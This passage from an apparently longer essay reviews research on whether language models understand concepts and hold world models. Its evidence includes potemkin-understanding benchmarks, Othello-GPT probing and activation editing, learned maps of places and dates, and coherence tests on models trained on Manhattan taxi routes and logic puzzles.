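The figure of 0.55 is double the models' error rate of 27.5%, so it can mislead readers into thinking that the models misclassified more than half of the examples. But the doubling does have a rationale. If a model knows the answers to 45% of the questions and guesses on the other 55%, it will get 27.5% of all the questions wrong, so 0.55 can be read as the proportion of questions on which it might as well have been guessing.

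Other features of the design make the results harder to interpret. A model asked to generate an example of a bias also had to include a second bias and avoid a third, and the game theory tasks could require every number in a table of payoffs to be different. A model could therefore understand the concept but fail one of the extra conditions. The samples are also small, since each model generated only one example per concept. Gemini 2.0 failed every time it generated an example in game theory, but that was nine failures at most. For the biases, the classification questions came from 40 posts in a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the one most of three psychologists chose. Some of the models' errors on these questions may be reasonable disagreements.

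The automatic test is supposed to give a lower bound, because an unexpected grade shows a misunderstanding in either the answer or the grading. That seems too strong, since the model might have made a careless slip or failed to make the "slightly wrong" answer wrong at all.

The incoherence results are the most interesting because they don't depend on labels from anyone but the model. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time. Among the models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini did so 1.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 2%. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. A model that is consistent but often wrong is more like a person with a stable misconception, although it may also have been consistent because it chose easy examples that it was unlikely to misjudge later.

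### Does the gap persist in newer models?

Nobody seems to have published potemkin benchmark results for the strongest models of 2026. Several related results suggest that the gap between stating an idea and using it persists, at least in smaller models.

*CORE* (2025) asked GPT-4o to describe the concepts, such as linear independence, involved in mathematics exercises it had failed through conceptual errors. In most cases GPT-4o described the concept accurately and thoroughly.

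Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a similar gap in questions about what people believe. In a typical story, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of mouldy crisps. The model is asked whether she knows about the mould, and whether she will pay for the crisps or complain. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered the first type of question correctly 99.4% of the time and the second type 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so the model must have been making the same mistake systematically, perhaps by predicting what someone who knew about the mould would do.

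Reminding the model of the person's state of mind raised its score on the second type from 28.9% to 63.2%. So the model could use the information when reminded of it, but often didn't do so unprompted. Showing it similar questions with their answers raised that score to 66.0%, but its score for judging whether the person had behaved reasonably fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the model had started to understand the idea better, we would not expect an improvement in one use of it to make another use worse.

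*KLEAR* (2026) tries to distinguish not knowing something from not being able to apply it. It tests eight models in Korean, using sets of questions that need the same knowledge but make it increasingly hard to apply. For the three Korean models, failure to apply knowledge accounted for 37.3% of errors at the lowest level and 76.9% at the highest, while lack of knowledge fell from 41.8% to 14.3%. Giving the models the relevant knowledge fixed most of the errors at the middle level, but at the highest level accuracy still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%, so the best models had few errors left.

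More reasoning doesn't always help. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot subtly falsified definitions, and 69 of them fooled every model. Models that reasoned sometimes filled in the missing part from their own knowledge and accepted the definition. Others wrote in their reasoning that the definition was flawed but accepted it anyway, which plainly fails the explanation test. But some of the falsifications are very slight. One definition of "conversational" describes an interaction that resembles a human dialogue but omits that it is between the user and the system, and many software engineers would probably accept that definition too.

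### How well do people do?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their questions to a group of people. They say people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, and they support this with selected examples. This matters because their argument requires that a person who can define a concept can also use it. The pupil in section 2 who memorised the explanation about the Moon is a counterexample, and there are many real ones. In *Peer Instruction* (1997), the physicist Eric Mazur writes that nearly every student can recite Newton's third law, which says that two objects push on each other equally hard, yet many believe that when a heavy truck hits a light car, the truck pushes harder.

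Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate the objection that a definition isn't a keystone if people can recite it without being able to apply it. They made the keystones stricter by also requiring several correct classifications, and found that models that met this standard were only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly. This supports their claim that a few right answers from a model don't guarantee many more, but it doesn't show that people are different.

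Psychologists call the overconfidence that Frank Keil found in people (section 1) the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The participants then wrote out step by step how a device works and rated themselves again, and their ratings dropped. Ratings for the plots of films hardly dropped.

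The illusion of explanatory depth is almost the opposite of the failure seen in language models, though it is sometimes offered as evidence that people do no better. Rozenblit and Keil's participants could use a zip but found that they couldn't explain how it worked, whereas the models in the potemkin study could explain a slant rhyme but then failed to recognise one. The illusion does show that the human standard in these comparisons is lower than we tend to assume.

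People are also sensitive to how a problem is presented. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and say which cards they must turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Typically about one person in ten gets it right. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, most people get it right, although the logic is the same. By Pashby's standard, people fail by a wider margin than any of the four models.

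Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse at base-9 arithmetic under time pressure, but could do it reliably with enough time. Pashby's results suggest that the same is now true of some models, if we count reasoning tokens as time. If people are allowed pencil and paper, a fair comparison would also let the models reason before answering.

### Rules that nobody states

In all of these experiments, the prompt states the new rule. Discovering the rule is harder. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the player in small games without explaining the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things and see what changes. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one,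 according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

This is better evidence of grasping dependences than a high score in base 9 would be. Players of these games learn what depends on what by intervening, which someone who had only watched the spring balance in section 1 could not do. Being able to follow a stated rule would not be enough.

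A player can finish a game with only a partial idea of its rules, so the scores don't show how fully the model understands them. To test this, we could stop the game, change one rule, and ask the model to predict which of its moves would still work. The scores also differ by almost 30 points between the adapted and standard setups. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this means that the model is a different system in each setup, so anyone making a claim about GPT-6.2 Astra's understanding should specify which setup they mean.

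### New proofs as evidence

The usual worry about the what-if test is memorisation, and new mathematical results are the strongest reply to it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions, each involving three variables, is satisfied. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method with no human input. A computer checked the proof of OpenAI's refutation line by line, as Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

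The models could not have found this answer in their training data, and the published literature would have misled them, since many papers assumed that the hypothesis was true. Whatever produced the refutation could draw correct inferences when the familiar assumption was false. By contrast, GPT-4o and GPT-5 performed close to chance when Yamin and colleagues gave them assumptions that contradicted common knowledge.

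Search may explain part of this success, but it can't be the whole explanation. If a system can make thousands of attempts and a proof checker discards the bad ones, one success is compatible with a great many failures, whereas the what-if test is about how reliably a system answers. But in 2026, an AI model also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra about which systems of polynomial equations can be reversed by other polynomials. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search, so something must have guided the model towards it.

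It is less clear how far that guidance extends. A proof answers one question, and mathematical dependence is only one kind of dependence. A system that can refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis could still misjudge what a shopper will do with a tube of mouldy crisps. Even within mathematics, a proof leaves more to test. A person who had discovered the faster method for 3-SAT could normally say which step would fail if each condition involved four variables, and whether that step could be repaired. Asking the model such questions about many different changes would be a what-if test.

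## Do models represent the state of the world inside?

A world model inside a network is easier to look for when the world is so small that we know everything in it. The best-known study of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who placed it doesn't tell us what colour it is now.

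Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello using only lists of moves such as "C5, C4". Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill. The training data didn't state that there was a board, or that C4 is next to C5. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

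To check whether the network had just memorized games, the researchers removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and retrained it. On games it had never seen, it still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to predict from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only multiply and add, misclassified at least 20.4% of the squares, while probes with one extra layer misclassified as few as 1.7%.

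A more flexible probe might be computing the board from traces of the moves. To check this, the researchers tried both kinds of probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. The lowest error rates were 26.7% for linear probes and 25.4% for the more flexible ones. The extra layer made almost no difference there, so the much better result in the trained network must be due to something the network had learned.

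The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each square "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, and linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a linear probe can't combine two facts in this way.

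In the inner-variables test, we should decide how to read the internal states before seeing the results (section 3), but a bad choice can fail a network that deserves to pass. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron that holds the square of the distance between them. Newton's law uses the square of the distance, so it may be a more natural variable than the distance itself, even though we could call it an awkward way to represent distance.

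### Editing the board

Suppose Black opens with C5, which turns the disc on D5 black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were white instead, C6 would be illegal, and B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. So if the network gets its moves from its internal board, changing D5 on that board should change its predictions in exactly this way.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of test by adjusting the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square, then letting the network continue. They had to repeat the adjustment at several layers because later layers partly reversed it. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the adjustment and 2.68 without it, both scored against the altered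 board.

The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. (The D5 example is such a board, since Black's first move always leaves exactly one white disc.) The network therefore can't have learned the right moves for these boards from games that contained them.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which gave 0.10 errors. They also erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with 0.02 errors.

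In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) retell an analogy for these experiments. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves but can't see the board. One day it starts calling out moves itself, nearly all of them legal. The friends find two kinds of seed on its perch, laid out in a grid that matches their game. They rearrange some of the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

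In the sense used here, then, Othello-GPT has a world model, since its internal board both matches the real one and guides its moves.

### Late in the game, and in larger networks

If the network always worked out its moves from its representation of the board, that representation should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move of the game, the correct moves often appear before the board is complete, and increasingly often as the game goes on. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, simpler cues may be enough to find the correct moves (section 9 returns to the network's shortcuts).

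However, editing the board still worked after the thirtieth move, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit, so the network was still using its board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have several mechanisms working side by side, or that it may make a quick guess in the early layers and correct it with the board later.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, some with 7 billion weights. With enough random games, all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. They also looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. On random games, the similarity after mapping was between 0.73 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

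Beckmann and Queloz cite this as evidence that different models arrive at strikingly similar representations of the board, but that claim seems too strong. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predicted move in random games was illegal 27% to 38% of the time. The models may have shared something simpler than an accurate representation of the board, such as which moves the players had already made.

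### Maps of places and dates

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. The best-known result for general language models comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. They also gave the models the names of 37,539 historical figures and trained probes to predict the year each one died.

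They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The largest model scored 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. Plotting the predictions for places produces a recognisable map of the world. But the score for places within New York City was only 0.36.

If the model represented only which country a place is in, a probe could still learn where each country is and put every place at its country's centre. The map would then be in the probe, not the model. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. The largest model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where chance is 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from other places but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned something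 map-like.

Results from 2026 make the maps look less impressive. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with *static word vectors*, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, calculated from which other words tend to appear nearby. Barenholtz averaged the vectors for the words in a place's name instead of running the name through a network, so word order and context made no difference. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which avoid confusion between places or people with the same name.

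| | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death | Median error for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The word vectors work because people write about different regions in different words. For example, the vectors for places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising". Llama-2 is clearly more precise about places, but a high R² doesn't require precise knowledge of where they are. Someone who knew only each place's country, and always guessed that country's average position, would score about 0.96, higher than any of the models. Within a country, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.36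 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude). When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically where such patterns come from. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that this regularity makes word vectors for the months form a circle, and find the same shape in large language models. The circle remains even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months, apparently because a hidden variable (presumably the time of year) affects which other words appear with each month.

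Text has these patterns because the world does, so the maps reflect something real that the model has picked up. Barenholtz argues that successful decoding can't show that language models have world models, but he doesn't claim that they lack them.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can succeed even if the network has no world model. For example, the probe may have learned the task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with *control tasks*, in which researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well must have memorised the labels, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the network. Testing a probe on a network with random weights, as in the Othello study, is a similar check.

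The information may also have been easy to read from the input, as the word vectors suggest was the case for much of the information in the maps. Or the network may hold the information but never use it (section 1).

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn these worries into definitions. Let x be the input, z the activations, y the output, and m a simplified state of the world, such as the board. The activations contain a model of the world if there is a simple function g, usually a linear one, such that

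g(z) = m

They then add three conditions:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function of x gives m.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function of y gives m.
- It is *causal* if m determines some aspect of the output, so that changing m inside the network changes that aspect in a predictable way.

Othello-GPT's board does well by these standards. The colours of the discs are not a linear function of the moves, a list of legal moves isn't enough to reconstruct the whole board, and the edits changed the model's predictions. The evidence for the maps is weaker. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that more work is needed to show that the maps are learned, since word statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that respond to place or date and ran some interventions on them, but they only conjecture that the maps are part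 of a larger model that Llama-2 uses for its predictions.

### Does a climate model understand jet streams?

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a sceptical argument that compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. A climate model calculates temperature, pressure, wind and so on at many points around the Earth. It may have no variable for jet streams, the bands of fast wind high in the atmosphere, but someone who knows what to look for can find them in its numbers. We wouldn't say that the climate model understands jet streams. According to the argument, finding the board in Othello-GPT's activations likewise isn't enough reason to say that it understands the board.

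Their first reply is that simple linear probes can read the whole board, although a deep network could have encoded it in a much more complicated way. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the board is only a product of a sophisticated classifier. But it doesn't distinguish Othello-GPT from the climate model, because the strength of a jet stream over the Atlantic is roughly the average wind speed at certain points, which is also a linear function.

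Beckmann and Queloz also argue that the representation has the same structure as the board. Each probe picks out directions in the space of possible activations. When they flattened these directions into two dimensions, neighbouring squares appeared next to each other in a recognisable grid. An ordinary computer program could store neighbouring squares anywhere in memory. But they acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network uses this arrangement. They also note that Li and colleagues saw a weaker, more jumbled grid with a random network, so the probing method may produce part of the pattern.

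Their third reply is that the board affects the network's moves, as the edits show. This is the strongest of the three because it rules out the board being a by-product that only the researchers use. Yet the climate model would probably pass this test too. If we slowed its jet stream, its storms would take different paths, much as they would in the real atmosphere.

It seems best to say that the climate model contains a model of jet streams, even if its programmers never named them. If we still don't want to say that it *understands* them, we must think that understanding requires something more, such as awareness or the ability to use the information for more than one purpose. The sceptic's example is therefore a good reason not to infer understanding from a world model alone, but it gives us little reason to doubt that Othello-GPT has a world model.

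Beckmann and Queloz also warn against drawing large conclusions from Othello-GPT, which they compare to the fruit fly in biology. Its world has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the list of moves completely determines the board. A network that can track this world may not be able to track an open-ended, noisy one. They take the late-game results to mean that a network may stop relying on its world model when a shortcut is available.

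### A record of the state is not yet a rule

A photograph of an Othello board records the position perfectly but contains nothing about how to play. In most of the accounts in section 2, understanding means grasping how things depend on one another, so a record of their current state is not enough. LOOK-UP's table of correct distances falls short for the same reason.

Much of the research described above concerns states of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, and Gurnee and Tegmark say that their maps are not a dynamic causal world model. Beckmann and Queloz treat tracking the state of the world as a lower level of understanding than grasping the principles that connect facts.

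Othello-GPT seems to have more than a record. Othello has two main rules, one for which moves are legal on a given board and one for how a move changes the board. The edits are good evidence that the network has learned something equivalent to the rule about legal moves, since it predicted the right moves even on impossible boards. Li and colleagues also measured how much changing each square would affect the network's top prediction. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. On Dellsén's view, understanding a move includes knowing what it does not depend on.

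A second network, trained on tournament games, was also sensitive to many squares further away. Beckmann and Queloz see this as a sign that it grasps how the parts of the board depend on each other. The sensitivity could also reflect habits of tournament players that have little to do with the rules.

There is less evidence about the rule for changing the board. Nanda and colleagues found a direction that marks which discs the latest move has flipped. When they subtracted it for one of these discs, the network's predictions mostly fitted a board on which that disc had not flipped, with 0.486 errors compared with 1.686. But the network has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it must reconstruct the board from the list of moves in some way other than replaying the game move by move, as a person would. Yuan and Søgaard found that when their best-trained models had to produce two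 moves in a row, the error rate rose from under 0.1% to between about 3% and 6%. Someone who had mastered both rules should find the second move about as easy as the first.

Even perfect results on these tests would not show whether the network has one general rule about trapped discs or hundreds of narrow ones, such as "C6 is legal for White if D5 is black and E4 is white".

A further experiment could edit the network's internal board and then continue the game. Suppose we turn D5 white after Black's opening move, and White then plays F5, which is legal only on the altered board. The disc on E5 should turn white in the internal board. If it does, that would show that one internal state leads to the next as the rules require. If it doesn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because the network might have rebuilt the board from the list of moves and lost our edit.

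Another test is to change a rule. We could train the network further on games in which diagonal lines no longer trap discs, using only positions where the change matters on the left half of the board. If its predictions also changed correctly on the right half, it would probably have a general rule about diagonals. If they didn't, it might have separate rules for each square or have learned that the left half is an exception.

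We could test the maps by changing a language model's activations to move a town north, then asking other questions about the town. The answers should give it longer days in June and a shorter distance to the North Pole, but the same founding year. If only the answer to "What is its latitude?" changed, the model would be storing the town's position as an isolated fact.

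## Do models treat the same situation the same way?

Two taxis heading for the same hotel reach the same street corner by different routes. Both can take the same turns from there, so someone giving directions can ignore how they reached the corner. In the same-situation test, we check whether a model also ignores the earlier route, and whether it treats taxis at different corners differently.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this test into two measurements and applied them to taxi routes, Othello and logic puzzles.

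### When are two situations the same?

The method works for any world that is a *deterministic finite automaton*. Such a world has a finite number of states, a fixed starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and move. An illegal move leads to a "reject" state with no way out. In the taxi world, a state consists of the taxi's current corner and its destination, and a move is one of eight compass directions.

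The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, lets us tell whether two histories lead to the same state by looking only at what can legally follow them. In the smallest automaton that fits the world, which has no duplicate states, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other. The shortest such continuation may be several moves long, and a test that looks only one move ahead will then miss the difference.

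Vafa and colleagues show how misleading such a test can be with *cumulative Connect-4*. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and, say, 1,000 rows. Nobody wins, and play continues until the grid is full, so the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A model that always picks a column at random has no information about the board. But each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of boards have no full column, and on those boards the model can't make an illegal move.

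Suppose column 1 holds 998 discs on one board and 990 on another, and the other columns are nearly empty. All seven moves are legal on both boards. Dropping three discs into column 1 is legal only on the second, so we have to look three moves ahead to find out whether a model can tell the boards apart.

The two measurements therefore use longer continuations, and both depend on which ones a model "accepts". Vafa and colleagues say that a model accepts a continuation if it gives each move in the sequence a probability above a threshold ε, usually 1%.

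*Compression* uses two histories that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first history and check whether it also accepts them after the second. If it rejects even one, the pair fails. The score is the proportion of pairs that pass, averaged over many states.

*Distinction* uses two histories, s₁ and s₂, that lead to different states. Let B be the set of continuations that are legal after s₁ and become illegal after s₂ only at their last move. Let D be the set of continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

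recall = |B ∩ D| / |B|

which is the proportion of the real differences that the model picks up. *Precision* is the reverse, the proportion of the differences in the model's behaviour that are real.

The random Connect-4 player treats all boards alike, so it gets a perfect score for compression and a recall of 0.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In the main experiment, the world is a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets joining them. Vafa and colleagues generated three sets of routes. The first has the shortest route for each of 2.9 million real taxi rides, the second has 31 million routes that are shortest under imaginary traffic delays, and the third has 91 million random walks. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained a separate transformer on each set.

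All three models did very well by the usual standards. Given a new origin and destination, the first model produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

| Training routes | Legal next moves | Corner found by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
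| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model told different situations apart almost perfectly, but it treated the same situation differently in half the cases. The other two models did badly on everything except the older tests.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each model's routes imply. Their program adds an imaginary street only when it can't follow a route on real ones. The random-walk model's map has streets labelled north-west that lead east, and others that would need flyovers. Random errors don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers added them to correct routes at the model's own rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

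The researchers then added detours by replacing each of the model's moves, with a fixed probability, with a random legal one. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's routes were valid. This fell to 69% when the probability was 1%, and to 8% when it was 10%. The routes in this set average nearly 40 moves, so at 1% about a third of them would have had a detour. About a third failed, so apparently one detour was usually enough to ruin a route. The random-walk model handled detours much better. Its routes were valid 97% of the time when they replaced half of its moves, and 74% when they replaced three quarters.

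### Does the model lack a map, or lose its place?

The compression scores depend heavily on the threshold, ε. In a smaller run, the random-walk model scored 0.16 with ε at 10%, 0.46 at 1%, 0.79 at 0.01%, and 0.99 at one in a million. At one in a million, the model accepts nearly everything, and its distinction recall falls to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that all three models are incoherent whatever the threshold. That seems right for the two shortest-route models, whose recall is never above 0.34, but harsh for the random-walk model, which at 0.01% scores 0.79 for compression, 1.00 for precision and 0.97 for recall.

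The random-walk model had also trained on its data only once. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a similar model for six passes through the same routes, and compression rose to 0.65. It rose to 0.71 when they also trained the model to predict its own next internal state, which pushes it to summarise the past instead of looking it up again at every move. With random detours at three quarters of the moves, 85% of the first model's routes and 95% of the second's were valid.

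Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) give the most important reply in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They looked inside the original random-walk model and found an accurate map. They could read off the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To check that the model uses this information, they edited its activations to change the taxi's represented position to a different intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model's next move was then usually correct for the new position. They also found an internal state that tracks the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

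This model fails the compression test because it makes mistakes during the continuation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that end at the same corner. The model had the right corner for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, though the model still nearly always had both starting corners right.

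The researchers trace the errors to how the model stores the map. It represents more than 4,500 corners as directions in a space of about 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap and a signal for one corner partly activates others (this is called *superposition*). On long rides that are still far from their destination, which are very rare in the training data, the signal for the true corner weakens and a wrong corner's signal can exceed it. Many of these mix-ups are harmless, because corners with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the true corner, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on rides with hostile detours rose from 63% to 72%, so 28% of those rides still failed.

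This model is like a driver who has a good map but sometimes loses track of where he is on it. Someone with a model-based view of understanding could say that it understands the layout of Manhattan but applies that understanding unreliably. On an ability-based view, its failures on long rides are direct evidence against its understanding. On either view, the map drawn from its routes poorly reflected the model's internal map.

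This explanation doesn't apply to the two shortest-route models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 12.7% of the corners from one and 17.1% from the other. The probes in the table above did much better, perhaps partly because they were scored on all positions together, so good results on frequently visited corners could make up for poor results on rarely visited ones.

People's mental maps can be impossible too. In 1983 the psychologists Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked residents of Cambridge, England, to estimate the angles at which streets meet. The estimates were biased towards right angles, so the angles between three streets that form a triangle added up to well over 180 degrees. Other researchers have found that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, north-east of San Diego, when it is north-west. We don't usually conclude from such mistakes that people don't know their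 way around.

But these are mistakes about angles and positions, and a person can make them and still know which street leads to which. The false streets on the models' maps are mistakes about those connections. However, people can look at street signs after a wrong turn, while the taxi models have only the list of moves. A fairer comparison would be with someone who directs a taxi by phone, hears every turn it makes, and gets no other information. Many people who know a city well would probably lose track before the sixtieth turn.

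### Why varied training seems to matter

The gap is even larger in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks from section 6 and found compression of 0.98 for the one trained on random legal games and 0.00 for the one trained on championship games. When the researchers replaced 1% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship network got through only 66% of games without an illegal move. When they replaced 10%, it got through only 5% of games. The other network got through at least 96%, even when they replaced half of the moves.

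A likely explanation is that in random games and random walks, many histories lead to each situation, and once the situation is known, the rest of the history doesn't help predict which moves are legal. The easiest way to predict well is then to keep track of the situation itself. Shortest routes reach each corner in far fewer ways and never include a wrong turn. A model trained on them can do well by learning typical sequences of moves, and its training doesn't penalise it for being unable to continue correctly after a detour.

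Part of the gap also has a less damning explanation. In championship games, the moves so far reveal something about who is playing, and two players may continue differently from the same board. So a model that predicts people's moves well should take the history into account. Similarly, a taxi's route so far may reveal where the imaginary traffic is. Using the history lowers a model's score on the compression test if it pushes the probability of some move across the threshold. But this can't explain the illegal moves after detours.

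Varied training sets are often larger as well, which makes it harder to tell whether variety or size is responsible. Yuan and Søgaard's Othello data, for example, included 132,588 championship games and nearly 24 million synthetic ones. The taxi study helps separate the two. The model trained on routes with traffic went through its data five times, for a total of about 8.4 billion tokens, while the random-walk model went through its 4.7 billion tokens once. So the random-walk model did far better after less training, although it saw more distinct routes.

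Random data isn't always best. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object to the arbitrary threshold and use a simpler standard, under which a model fails if an opponent can get it to choose an illegal move. All 24 chess models they trained failed. Of the models with ordinary next-token training, the one trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of its games against an opponent who played at random. The one trained on 16 million games between people did so in only 11%. This may be partly because a model that has learned from decent players beats a random opponent quickly and so has fewer chances to make an illegal move. But the training data also has to vary in ways that matter for the test, and millions of games between people of different strengths may be varied enough.

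### Seating puzzles for language models

These are all small networks trained on one kind of data, while general language models are trained on far more varied text. Vafa and colleagues therefore also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. A state in these puzzles is the set of seating arrangements that are still possible. For example, "Ann is in seat 2" and "Bob is two seats away from Carl" lead to the same state, because both leave only the two arrangements with Ann in the middle. So a model should give the same answers about which further statements are possible, whichever of the two it is given.

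GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed a single arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. The highest compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 (110B), and no other model scored above 0.35. (Vafa and colleagues write that no model got above 40%, which overlooks the Qwen result.)

A score of 0.21 is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers tried five further statements for each pair, and a single disagreement made the pair fail. If disagreements were independent, GPT-4 would have contradicted itself on about 27% of the statements, and Qwen on about 12%. Those rates are still high for a puzzle with six possible arrangements.

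All eight models are now old, and there doesn't seem to be a published repeat with the leading models of 2026. The closest is *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses puzzles about putting things in order. Some versions reverse part of the clues, for example by changing "A is before B" to "B is after A". GPT-5 got 90.5% of these right when the reversed clues mostly came from the end of the chain and 82.8% when they came from random places along it, although the logic was the same. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026), models changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of problems when the problems were reworded in logically equivalent ways. That rate was about 20 points higher than random variation in the models' output would produce.

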